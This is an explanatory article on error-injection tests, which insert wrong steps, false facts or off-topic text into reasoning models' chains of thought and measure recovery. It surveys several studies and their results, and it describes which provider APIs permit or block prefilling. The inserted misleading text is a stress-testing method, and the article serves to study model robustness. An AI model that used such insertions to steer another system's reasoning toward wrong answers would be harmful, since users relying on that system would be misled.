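# Error-injection and prefilled-mistake tests of recovery in reasoning models

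## How a mistake is inserted into a model's reasoning and recovery is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. For a competition mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words, including false starts and checks. In an error-injection test, the experimenter stops the model partway through the trace, adds a wrong step or other disruptive text as if the model had written it, and lets the model continue. The main measurement is how often the model still reaches the correct answer. Some studies also record whether the model's continuation mentions the mistake.

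Recovery matters because models make mistakes and because their traces now also include text they didn't write. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, point out that the traces of models working as agents increasingly contain tool outputs, code execution results, and retrieved documents. Any of these can be wrong or irrelevant.

### Why a model continues text it did not write

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until it draws a token that means "stop". The probabilities for each token in a trace therefore depend on all the tokens before it.

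A chat is a single sequence of tokens in which special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. A prefill is text that an experimenter places after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from the last prefilled token. The sequence is the model's only input, and it contains no record of which tokens the model sampled and which someone typed. The model therefore processes a prefilled mistake such as "12 × 7 = 74" as it would if it had sampled those tokens itself. It might still infer from the style that it didn't write a passage, an ability researchers call prefill awareness.

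*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a minimal example of how much the markers matter, in which the inserted sentence gives the answer to 1 + 1 as 3. The model in the example objects and answers 2 when that sentence is in the user's message, but ends its turn without correcting the error when the sentence is in its own turn.

### Training regimes and exposure bias

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that objective but applies it to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher, and for reasoning models it is usually SFT on the teacher's traces. OpenThinker3-7B, one of the models in Li and Goyal's study, learned this way from 1.2 million mathematics and coding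 examples that its developers drew from a larger model, QwQ-32B.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), the model writes its own traces for questions whose answers a program can check, and training makes the traces with correct final answers more probable. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples a group of traces for each question and scores each trace against the group's average. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, count a model as a reasoning model if it learned to write long traces through such RL or was distilled from a model that did.

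Training regimes differ in whose text the model learns to continue. In pretraining, SFT and distillation, the model learns to continue text that someone else wrote, and in a distillation set that text often comes from a solution that ended correctly. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A model can be excellent at continuing good prefixes and still have learned very little about what to write after a bad one. RL should in principle narrow the gap, because the model generates the prefixes itself and a trace that recovers from a mistake earns the same reward as one that never made a mistake.

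An ordinary benchmark score is a poor guide to recovery because it mixes how often a model errs with how often it recovers. Suppose that each step of a 100-step trace has a 1% chance of containing an error that spoils the answer unless the model repairs it, and that the steps are independent. A model that never repairs an error finishes 37% of its traces correctly, while one that repairs nine errors in ten finishes about 90% correctly. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps are not independent. By inserting the error, the experimenter controls how often errors occur and can measure how often the model recovers.

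### The general form of the test

Take a question *q* with a known correct answer *a\**, and a prefix *r* of the model's trace, which may be empty. The experimenter adds an insertion *e* and samples *N* continuations from the model *M*, given *q*, *r* and *e* in that order. Each continuation ends in an answer *aᵢ*, and a checker compares it with *a\**. The recovery rate is the share of correct answers:

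$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*], \qquad a_i \sim M(\cdot \mid q, r, e)$$

Studies then average this over many questions. The baseline rate *B* is the same quantity measured without the insertion, with the model continuing from its own unaltered prefix. The drop, *B* − *R*, measures the damage from the insertion. A recovery rate of 75% is poor if the baseline is 100% but very good if it is 78%.

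The reasoning before the insertion nearly always comes from the model being tested. Li and Goyal let a model solve a question, keep the first 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its trace, cutting at the end of a sentence, and append the insertion. von Recum and colleagues split a trace into steps at the blank lines and intervene at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They discard everything after the chosen step and sample eight continuations for each insertion. With seven kinds of insertion, this comes to 280 continuations for each problem and model, or about 1.5 million for nine models on 600 mathematics problems.

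Both studies use only questions that the tested model can solve without interference, because a wrong answer to a question the model would fail anyway can't be attributed to the inserted mistake. Von Recum and colleagues began with 2,360 olympiad problems with numerical answers and kept 600 that every model in the study had answered correctly. They also allowed at most 20 problems to share the same answer, because a few common answers made up more than half of the responses and a model could have appeared to recover by guessing. This filtering leaves questions that are fairly easy for the models concerned, so the recovery rate on problems at the edge of a model's ability remains unmeasured.

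The filter can also replace a measured baseline, but this is less accurate. Li and Goyal report an average recovery rate of 74.9% on mathematics questions that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. They compare this with an original solve rate of 100%, a drop of 25.1 percentage points. But a question that a model solves 95% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of passing an eight-out-of-eight filter. A baseline measured on new attempts would probably be slightly under 100%, which would make the drop slightly smaller. The correction is unlikely to be large compared with 25 points, but it matters when the reported drop is only two or three. Measuring the baseline on new continuations from the unaltered prefix avoids this problem.

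Tsui controls for ability in another way, by showing the model the same error in a user's message. If the model corrects the error there but not in its own turn, lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure.

### What experimenters insert

Every common type of perturbation can be applied to this question: "A baker buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 30 eggs. How many are left?" In an unperturbed trace, the model computes 12 × 7 = 84 and then 84 − 30 = 54.

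| Perturbation | Example in the egg problem | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | "12 × 7 = 74." | Redo the multiplication |
| False fact | "Multiplying by 7 is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 7." | Reject a general rule |
| Misleading opening | At the very start of the trace: "The 30 eggs come on top of the purchase, so this is an addition problem." | Abandon a wrong approach |
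| Off-topic text | "Okay, so I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5." | Return to the question |
| Harmless rewording | "Seven boxes of a dozen make 84 eggs." | Carry on as before |
| Truncation | The trace stops after "12 × 7 = 84." | Answer at once, or finish the work, depending on the test |

A truncation adds no error, so *e* is empty or just a request for the answer. The harmless rewording is a control. If performance falls after a correct paraphrase, some of the fall after a wrong step may come from the unfamiliar wording rather than the mistake. von Recum and colleagues use two such controls, which they class as benign: a paraphrase of the whole trace so far, and one correct step by a different model. Their neutral insertions are a step made unreadable by mixing in random characters, and a paragraph of Wikipedia. Their adversarial insertions are a wrong step, an invented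 mathematical fact, and the start of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic.

Li and Goyal insert off-topic reasoning that the tested model itself wrote for a different question. The inserted text therefore matches the model's own style, and a model that blindly continues it ends up answering the wrong question. Misleading openings are more contentious. Von Recum and colleagues object that earlier work using them resembles an attack through the prompt, because the tested model wrote none of the trace before the intervention.

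Writing a good mistake is difficult, and experimenters mostly use another language model to do it. In one worked example from von Recum and colleagues, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number produces a number that is 12 less than nine times the original (the answer is 64). The example's invented fact, that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front, is plainly false, since for 64 those two values are 576 and 564. However, the printed "wrong continuation" only restates the problem correctly, saying that the new number is 500 plus the original and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. One example doesn't show how common such harmless "errors" are among the thousands of insertions in the study, but each one in a test set raises the measured recovery rate. Tsui had one model write errors into solutions of school mathematics problems and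 a second model confirm that each error led to a wrong final answer.

In all these designs the inserted text is off-policy, meaning that the tested model did not write it freely in that context. The on-policy alternative is to collect natural errors, which the model makes unprompted. These are more realistic but harder to interpret. Tsui argues that a model that leaves its own error uncorrected may never have had the knowledge to avoid it, whereas researchers can insert an error into a problem that the model demonstrably understands.

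### One mistake and three continuations

Suppose the model has begun the egg problem with the prefix *r*, "First, find how many eggs the baker bought." The experimenter adds the false step *e*, "12 × 7 = 74", and samples three continuations.

| Type | Continuation | Final answer | Recovered? | Mistake mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected aloud | "Then 74 − 30 = 44. Wait, 12 × 7 is 84, not 74. So 84 − 30 = 54." | 54 | Yes | Yes |
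| Silent recovery | "The baker uses 30 of them, which leaves 54." | 54 | Yes | No |
| Carried through | "Then 74 − 30 = 44, so 44 eggs are left." | 44 | No | No |

The recovery rate is two in three, or 67%. If three continuations from the untouched prefix all end in 54, the baseline is 100% and the drop is 33 points, though three samples are far too few for a reliable estimate. A scorer who required a written correction would report 33% for the same three texts, and one who checked only whether most continuations were right would count the question as a complete success.

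In the silent recovery, the model writes, in effect, that 74 minus 30 is 54. It may have recomputed 84 internally without writing it down, or it may have reached the answer from the question alone, with the written steps playing little part. Checking only the final answer cannot distinguish these cases. In the continuation that ends in 44, the subtraction is valid and follows from the trace. That counts as a failure here, but it would have been the more reassuring result for the researchers who first inserted mistakes to find out whether conclusions depend on the written steps.

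A program can check a numerical answer by comparing it with the correct one. Tsui instead uses a language model to judge whether each completion reaches the correct answer. In a trial, three judge models all agreed on 95% of 238 samples.

### Which models researchers can test

Anyone who has a model's weights can prefill any part of its token sequence, which is the main reason the literature relies heavily on open-weight models. All 15 models in Li and Goyal's study have open weights, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Tsui also chose mostly open models because few closed ones allowed the necessary control, but the study does include two older Claude models.

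Closed models have since become harder to test. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Claude models up to the 4.5 generation accept a prefill as long as they remain in service, and all other Claude models reject it. Even where a prefill works, it turns off the model's extended thinking, so an outside researcher can insert a mistake into an old Claude model's visible answer but not into its reasoning trace. Editing the trace afterwards doesn't work either, because the API returns Claude's thinking in encrypted blocks, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new check that rejects a request if the text before such a block has changed. The check applies to every account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, so the obstacle to recovery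 research seems to be a side effect.

Google also blocks prefilling. Its documentation for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that a request that ends with a model turn returns an error, and Google instructs developers who move to Gemini 4 to remove prefilled model turns. OpenAI's interface does not show reasoning tokens, and developers can pass reasoning from one call to the next only as items they cannot read.

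DeepSeek is the exception among these providers. A beta feature of its hosted service lets users write the beginning of the model's answer and, in thinking mode, the beginning of its chain of thought, which is enough to run an error-injection test.

As a weaker substitute, experimenters can still test Claude by writing a mistake into an earlier assistant message, which Anthropic allows, and following it with a new user message. The model then starts a fresh turn with a finished answer behind it, so the task is closer to reviewing than to recovering in the middle of a thought. To test recovery within the reasoning trace, outsiders have to rely on open-weight models, DeepSeek's service, or whatever the closed laboratories publish about their own systems.

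## The view that reasoning models recover from most inserted mistakes

On this view, a reasoning model that can solve a problem will usually still solve it after someone inserts a mistake into its trace. The strongest evidence comes from a study by von Recum and colleagues (ICLR 2026). On mathematics problems, eight of the nine models they tested reached the right answer in more than 90% of continuations after an inserted wrong step, wherever in the trace it appeared.

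### Finding a mistake in a finished trace

Evidence from before reasoning models suggested the opposite. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle: closing a string of brackets, logical deduction, arithmetic, tracking objects that people swap, and sorting words alphabetically. A program marked the first wrong step in the bracket puzzles, and annotators without special expertise marked it in the others, agreeing almost perfectly with one another. Models tested on the resulting dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, have to identify that step.

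GPT-4 did best of the five language models in the study, but even with its best overall prompting method it identified the exact step containing the mistake in only 53% of traces. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its answers improved on all five tasks. The models seemed to struggle mainly with finding mistakes, since they could often fix one once they knew its location.

Von Recum and colleagues gave the same dataset to reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of times some of them found the exact step, alongside GPT-4's results from the older study.

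| Model | Brackets | Deduction | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole trace at once | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4, best prompt for each task | 44.3 | 67.7 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 44.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.4 | 31.4 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 30.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

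Reasoning models are better at finding mistakes, but the study's comparison exaggerates the gap. It uses GPT-4's scores from a test that showed it the whole trace and required it to name the mistaken step immediately, without writing any reasoning. Tyen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the trace one step at a time, in some runs with written reasoning. With the best of these prompts, GPT-4 slightly beats QwQ-32B on deduction and comes close on shuffled objects, but QwQ-32B still leads by 46 percentage points on arithmetic. GPT-4's best score on the bracket task comes from a sample of the traces.

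A fairer comparison is between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. The reasoning version is far ahead on word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%) and clearly ahead on brackets and deduction. The two are nearly level on arithmetic (76.4% and 76.0%) and shuffled objects (83.8% and 82.9%), so some of the improvement since GPT-4 came with newer models in general.

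### The design of the recovery experiment

To test recovery rather than review, von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine open-weight models while they were reasoning. Five were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs: four Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. The others are Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion parameters), LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

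The researchers also used 231 science problems, from collections of university and entrance-exam questions, and 326 logic problems, including some about shuffled objects and formal fallacies. As with the 600 olympiad mathematics problems, they kept only those that all nine models had solved. They tested each model on every problem with seven interventions at five insertion points, and generated eight continuations each time, for a total of 2.9 million across the three subjects.

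Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, wrote the insertions that had to fit the trace. For the wrong step, it was prompted to act as an "evil mathematician" and write a plausible step that leads down an incorrect path. The wrong step and the invented fact come after the tested model's last step. The Wikipedia paragraph and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought replace that step, and another intervention garbles it with random characters until they make up a third of its length. Only the paraphrase changes anything earlier in the trace, so under the other six interventions the tested model still has the question and nearly all of its own correct work in its context.

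The study's main measure is majority robustness, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations are correct. Most models score close to 100% in most conditions, but a model that got exactly five of the eight continuations right on every problem would also score 100%. The appendix gives a mean for each condition that appears to be the plain recovery rate. The table below averages these means over the nine models for the mathematics problems.

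| Intervention | Recovery, inserted at 10% | Recovery, inserted at 90% | Lowest model at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 96.0% | 98.5% | 85.1% (Qwen 1.5B) |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | 86.5% | 96.3% | 77.9% (Llama 8B) |
| Random characters | 93.0% | 96.7% | 80.2% (Qwen 1.5B) |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7% | 92.3% | 73.0% (Qwen 1.5B) |
| Wrong step | 95.3% | 98.1% | 81.6% (Qwen 1.5B) |
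| Invented fact | 96.1% | 98.1% | 82.9% (Qwen 1.5B) |
| Unrelated opening | 86.2% | 93.5% | 48.7% (EXAONE 32B) |

### How little a wrong step costs

The study reports no recovery rate for untouched prefixes, so the best available baseline is a correct step written by another model. Compared with that baseline, a wrong step at the 10% point lowers the recovery rate by less than one percentage point in mathematics. In science, the average recovery rate is 87.6% after a wrong step and 88.6% after a correct one. In logic, the figures are 91.9% and 93.8%. These small differences are the best argument for the view that models recover from most inserted mistakes.

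The science results look worse, but more than a tenth of the continuations there fail even after a correct step. The filter seems to have required only one correct answer from each model, and a model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Most of the failures in science are therefore probably unrelated to the inserted mistake.

The argument depends on the inserted wrong steps containing real mistakes. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand and had GPT-5.1 judge 300 more, but they describe no similar check of the wrong steps, and the one example they print is harmless. If a fifth of the wrong steps were harmless, the true effect would be about a quarter larger than the measured one, which would still be small. The conclusion would change only if most of them were harmless.

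A wrong step does little harm, and only slightly more early than late, after accounting for failures unrelated to the inserted step. The study reports that early insertions are generally more damaging, but recovery after a correct step also rises from 96.0% to 98.5% between the 10% and 90% points. A model that resumes early has more work left, and so more chances to fail. Position matters more for two other interventions. A paraphrase lowers recovery by 9.5 percentage points at the 10% point and 2.2 at the 90% point, and an unrelated opening lowers it by 9.8 and 5.0.

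Some results fall far below the averages. After an early unrelated opening, EXAONE-Deep-32B recovers only 49% of the time in mathematics and 41% in logic, although it recovers from more than 99% of early wrong steps in both. QwQ-32B has trouble with inserted Wikipedia text, and more so when the text comes later. Its recovery rate in mathematics falls from 85% when the text is inserted at the 10% point to 77% at the 90% point. Neither model is generally weak, and these results don't fit a simple rule that bigger models recover better.

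That rule does hold at the bottom of the range. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is usually the worst of the nine, and in logic it recovers from only 57% of early wrong steps. But even after a correct step, it reaches the right answer only 65% of the time. Its main problem is general unreliability, which the wrong step makes somewhat worse.

Recovery does not seem to require being able to locate the mistake. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B locates the mistake in only 31% of the deduction traces and 42% of the bracket traces in BIG-Bench Mistake. In the recovery experiment's logic problems, which include puzzles of both kinds, it reaches the right answer after 98.6% of early wrong steps. The two tests aren't fully comparable, since the recovery experiment uses only problems that the model had already solved. A model can also recover without working out where the trace went wrong.

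### Repeated mistakes and exchanged models

A single mistake is a mild test, so von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five successive wrong steps into the logic traces, starting 30% of the way through. The model wrote one paragraph of its own between insertions.

| Model | After one wrong step | After five |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9% | 98.2% |
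| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |

The scores of the two strongest models barely change. The 7-billion-parameter model's score falls steadily, by about 2.3 points for each further wrong step. Inserting several wrong steps also reveals differences between models that score similarly after one. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B are less than one point apart after one wrong step but more than four points apart after five.

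In another experiment, one model began the trace and a different one took over after the intervention at the 30% point. When QwQ-32B took over, about 98% of the continuations ended correctly, whichever model had written the beginning, compared with about 67% when the 1.5-billion-parameter model took over. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the model that continues, even when a stronger model wrote the beginning.

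QwQ-32B had written the beginning of the trace itself in some of these runs, but in the others it was continuing a trace it had no part in writing. Unfamiliar text alone evidently does not prevent it from recovering. It may have recovered by starting over, though, because a high recovery rate does not show how much of the earlier trace the model used.

### Expressions of doubt

The study proposes that models recover by expressing doubt. Typical examples come from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's responses to the problem about putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery and the American Constitution, the model writes that its problem is about a two-digit number and refocuses. After the invented fact about multiples of nine, it writes "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returns to the correct equation. After an opening about bias in machine learning, it continues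 with an example about facial recognition, then writes that it has gone off track.

Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label each of the 20 sentences after an insertion. A sentence counted as doubtful if it indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant material. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences received that label. The share jumped immediately after an insertion, most strongly after neutral and adversarial text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. This suggests that models deal with a disruption immediately and then continue reasoning as usual.

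The classifier agreed well with four human annotators, but it labelled as doubtful 12% of the test sentences that plainly expressed no doubt. Much of the 15.3% baseline may therefore be mislabelling. When the researchers grouped the sentences labelled doubtful by meaning, the ten largest groups included routine work on periodic functions and on greatest common divisors. The jump after a mistake is inserted seems too large to come from such mislabelling.

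It is less clear that doubt causes recovery. Traces that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than traces that failed, so most failed traces also included some. Doubt also appears when there is no mistake. After a correct step by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B writes "Wait", checks the step and accepts it. It seems to react to something unexpected in the text and only then check for a mistake.

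Evidence suggests that models' internal activations differ between traces that recover from an inserted mistake and traces that don't. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, and applied it to school mathematics traces with injected errors. The probe labelled at least 98.6% of the traces that recovered as recovering, but it gave the same label to between 34% and 70% of the traces that failed. Since both groups contained the same style of corrupted reasoning, the probe must be detecting more than the corruption. It would still miss too many failures to be a good warning system, and the result does not show that the internal signal causes the recovery.

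### Paraphrasing and the loss of doubt

The most interesting support for the doubt explanation comes from paraphrasing. A paraphrase contains no mistake, yet it lowers recovery more consistently than any other intervention in the study. The share of doubtful sentences falls to 6.8% in the rewritten part of the trace and is still only 7.6% in the model's continuation. The instruct model that writes the paraphrase makes hesitant reasoning read more like a textbook solution, and the tested model continues in that style. Seven of the nine models then write traces that are 22% to 62% shorter.

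Inaccurate paraphrases explain little of the loss. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the mathematics paraphrases and 98% of the science paraphrases equivalent to the originals, yet the loss at the 10% point is larger in science. Average recovery in science at that point is 77.0% after a paraphrase, compared with 88.6% after a correct step. The lowest recovery rate is 56%, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B in science after an early paraphrase.

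Von Recum and colleagues conclude that a model stripped of its expressions of doubt stops checking itself and finishes too early. Two of their own results count against this explanation. QwQ-32B shortens its traces by 44% after a paraphrase but still solves 99% of the mathematics problems. In logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model does better after a paraphrase than after any other intervention, at all five insertion points. The paraphrase comes from a model more than twenty times its size, so the clearer wording may help it more than the loss of doubt hurts.

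A paraphrase also changes the trace's vocabulary, step length and general register, not just the amount of doubt. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell disturbed traces from undisturbed ones, and the classifiers were most accurate for paraphrases, at up to 99.6%. The tested models clearly process paraphrased traces differently from their own. Removing only the sentences expressing doubt would be a better test of the explanation.

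### Adding "Wait"

To test the effect of doubt more directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each insertion in the logic problems and measured the change in majority robustness. At the 10% point, the average gain across the models was 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening, about 3 points after a Wikipedia paragraph or a paraphrase, 2.2 after random characters, 1.1 after an invented fact and 0.9 after a wrong step.

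This is causal evidence because only the word changed. It mainly shows that "Wait" helps a model turn back from a wrong topic. EXAONE-Deep-32B, which often follows unrelated openings, gained the most from early additions of the word, 10.9 points on average across all interventions, while QwQ-32B gained only 0.3. After a wrong step, there was little room for improvement because the models already did nearly as well as after a correct one. Tsui found that "Wait" helps models without reasoning training much more.

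The researchers suggest training models to write "Wait" more readily after a disruption, by adding examples of recovery to the fine-tuning data or by rewarding more varied reasoning styles in RL. They did not test either proposal.

### What recovery costs in extra text

A model may have to write much more to recover. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of the disturbed trace, excluding the inserted text, with that of the undisturbed original. For the median model, a wrong step lengthens the trace by 16%, an invented fact by 20%, an unrelated opening by 35% and a Wikipedia paragraph by 158%.

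The study's averages are much higher than these medians because of two models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 665% more after a Wikipedia paragraph. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lengthens its traces by 331% to 625% after every intervention. Because this includes a 404% increase after a correct step, the extra text can hardly come from dealing with a mistake. It seems more likely that this model largely starts over whenever it has to resume mid-trace, though the study doesn't establish this. For the other eight models, a correct step changes the length by less than 14%.

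In practice, an agent's tools can return documents as irrelevant as the Wikipedia paragraph, and the user pays for every token the model writes while getting back to the task. Long recoveries also don't guarantee success. QwQ-32B writes 167% more after a Wikipedia paragraph and still fails 15 to 24% of the time in mathematics.

### Easy problems and the models' own mistakes

The researchers kept only problems that even the 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve, so the test was easiest for the strongest models. After a disruption, QwQ-32B can simply solve such a problem again. The disruptions were also short, and Li and Goyal measured much lower recovery with longer distractions.

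A model's own mistakes are more likely to occur on problems that it finds hard. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looks for such mistakes in traces that models wrote without interference, and measures how often a trace with at least one failure still ends correctly. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recover two to three times as often as instruct models, which lack reasoning training. This supports the claim that reasoning models are better at recovering, but on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the instruct models recover more often.

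Reasoning models recover from their own detected failures far less often than from inserted mistakes. On VisualPuzzles, they recover from only 23.0% of these failures, well below the 95% recovery rate after an inserted wrong step. In traces without a detected failure, both kinds of model reach 96 to 99% accuracy. Both recovery measurements can be right. When a model makes a mistake by itself, it often doesn't know how to solve the problem, which also makes the mistake hard to repair. An inserted mistake interrupts a model that was on its way to the right answer.

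## The view that recovery is fragile and unrelated to benchmark scores

Other experiments with the same basic method found much worse recovery. Models often failed problems they otherwise solved reliably once their trace contained irrelevant or misleading reasoning, and benchmark scores were a poor guide to how often this happened. On one set of mathematics questions that 15 models could all solve, the model with the best benchmark score recovered from a distraction 33% of the time, while a model about a twentieth of its size recovered 98% of the time.

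### Identifying unhelpful reasoning and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared models' ability to identify unhelpful reasoning with their ability to recover from it. In the first test, a model read a question and a piece of reasoning and judged whether the reasoning was useful for that question. In the second, the researchers put the same reasoning at the start of the model's own trace and let the model continue.

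The tests used four kinds of unhelpful reasoning, called thoughts. One question gives a polynomial p of degree 5 with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, and asks the model for p(8), which is 3/56.

| Kind of thought | Where it came from | Example for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | The researchers wrote 15 by hand from common filler phrases | Rambling that announces an answer without giving one |
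| Irrelevant | A model's trace for a different question | Reasoning about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A model's trace for a slightly altered question | A solution for p(6) of a degree-3 polynomial |
| Incorrect | A failed trace by a 1.5-billion-parameter model | A solution that arrives at 1/9 |

The 2,064 questions came from five collections covering mathematics, science and programming. The main subjects were five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

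The models judged most thoughts well. Accuracy generally rose with size, and the large models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. The models had much more trouble with incorrect thoughts, and were worse at judging whether a solution was right than at solving the same question from scratch. They also accepted correct solutions far more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, so they may tend to accept any reasoning that addresses the right question.

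The models were much worse at recovery. Without inserted thoughts, every model averaged more than 70% accuracy. Accuracy fell after all four kinds of thought, and fell most after irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting ones. The largest drop was 92% of a model's original accuracy.

Some of this contrast may come from the instructions. The prompt in the judging test specifies what to check, namely whether the thought solves the given question or a different one. The recovery test contains no such hint. Yang and colleagues therefore tried adding an instruction to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts, but accuracy changed by only −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts and by 2 to 13 points after the others. Even then, accuracy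 after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts reached at most about half its normal level.

However, the full-length thoughts are an unusually harsh test. The examples of misdirecting and incorrect thoughts end with a boxed final answer, where a trace would normally stop, so the model has to reopen what looks like a finished solution. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested had to recover from only a single bad step, usually with much of the solution still to write.

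### Larger models and short distractions

Yang and colleagues also cut irrelevant thoughts to their first 10%, which removes the finished solution. After these short thoughts, larger models did worse than smaller ones. The smallest of the five distilled models was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although it is weaker without interference. They found similar patterns in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. EXAONE-Deep-32B also followed unrelated openings most often of the models in von Recum and colleagues' study.

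Larger models' disadvantage shrank as the irrelevant thought got longer, and after the full-length version, size made little difference. Larger models may do worse because they are better at continuing a text consistently with what came before, which normally helps them but here keeps them on the wrong topic. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The researchers read 30 responses in which the 70-billion-parameter model recovered from a short irrelevant thought and 30 in which it did not. In 16 of the recoveries, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its answer after the trace. In the other five, it was right by chance, as can happen with multiple-choice questions.

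In 28 of the 30 failed traces, the model carried on with the inserted topic. 29 of the 30 also contained at least one moment where the model stopped to reconsider, but it was checking its work on the wrong question. This weakens the idea that expressions of doubt bring about recovery, because a model can express doubt about a calculation without checking whether the calculation is relevant.

### The prefix dominance trap

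An off-topic passage is an artificial bad start. Luo, Du and colleagues, in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), used bad starts that the models had produced themselves. They had QwQ-32B and several distilled Qwen models write 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each model, they picked ten problems that it had solved in only some attempts, and kept the first 15% of the tokens from one failed solution to each. The same model then wrote 16 continuations of each of these beginnings.

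Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models solved the same problems freely. The researchers call this the prefix dominance trap, because a short beginning largely determines how the attempt ends.

They did not check that the beginnings contained mistakes. They chose them because the attempts later failed, and this choice alone lowers accuracy if some openings are more promising than others. Suppose that half of a model's openings to a problem lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The model then solves the problem 60% of the time overall. But seven out of eight failed attempts start with a weak opening, so new continuations from failed attempts succeed only 37.5% of the time. In general, if *p* is the chance that an opening leads to the right answer and *p̄* is its average, the expected drop is

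$$\bar{p} - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{attempt failed}\,] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{1-\bar{p}}$$

A drop of almost 20 points shows that models often can't make up for a weak opening, since the drop would be zero if they always could. But an opening may be weak because it takes an unpromising approach, not because it contains an identifiable error. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with only ten openings per model.

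Other work with failed attempts also suggests that recovery is fragile. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which a model rewrote the last quarter of a wrong solution to a 2025 AIME problem and continued with similar faulty reasoning. According to the paper, this is typical, and the new ending may lead to a different wrong answer. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) measures how accuracy falls as a model is given more of a failed attempt, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. The test uses 131 questions that every model in the comparison had answered both correctly and incorrectly, with 32 continuations from each prefix.

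*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting a reasoning trace with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could greatly change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. The paper tested distilled models trained on a mix of DeepSeek-R1's traces, which often backtrack, and DeepSeek-V3's more linear solutions.

### Advice from parallel attempts

To help models out of the trap, Luo and colleagues let parallel attempts at a problem share summaries of their progress. At regular intervals, each attempt pauses for a summary of at most 256 tokens, receives a few of the other attempts' summaries, and continues. In one version, a program picks the summaries that differ most from the attempt's own, to introduce approaches it hasn't tried.

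This exchange reduced the drop after a bad beginning from 19.88 to 7.81 points for the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A model that starts badly can therefore still change course when it receives new information.

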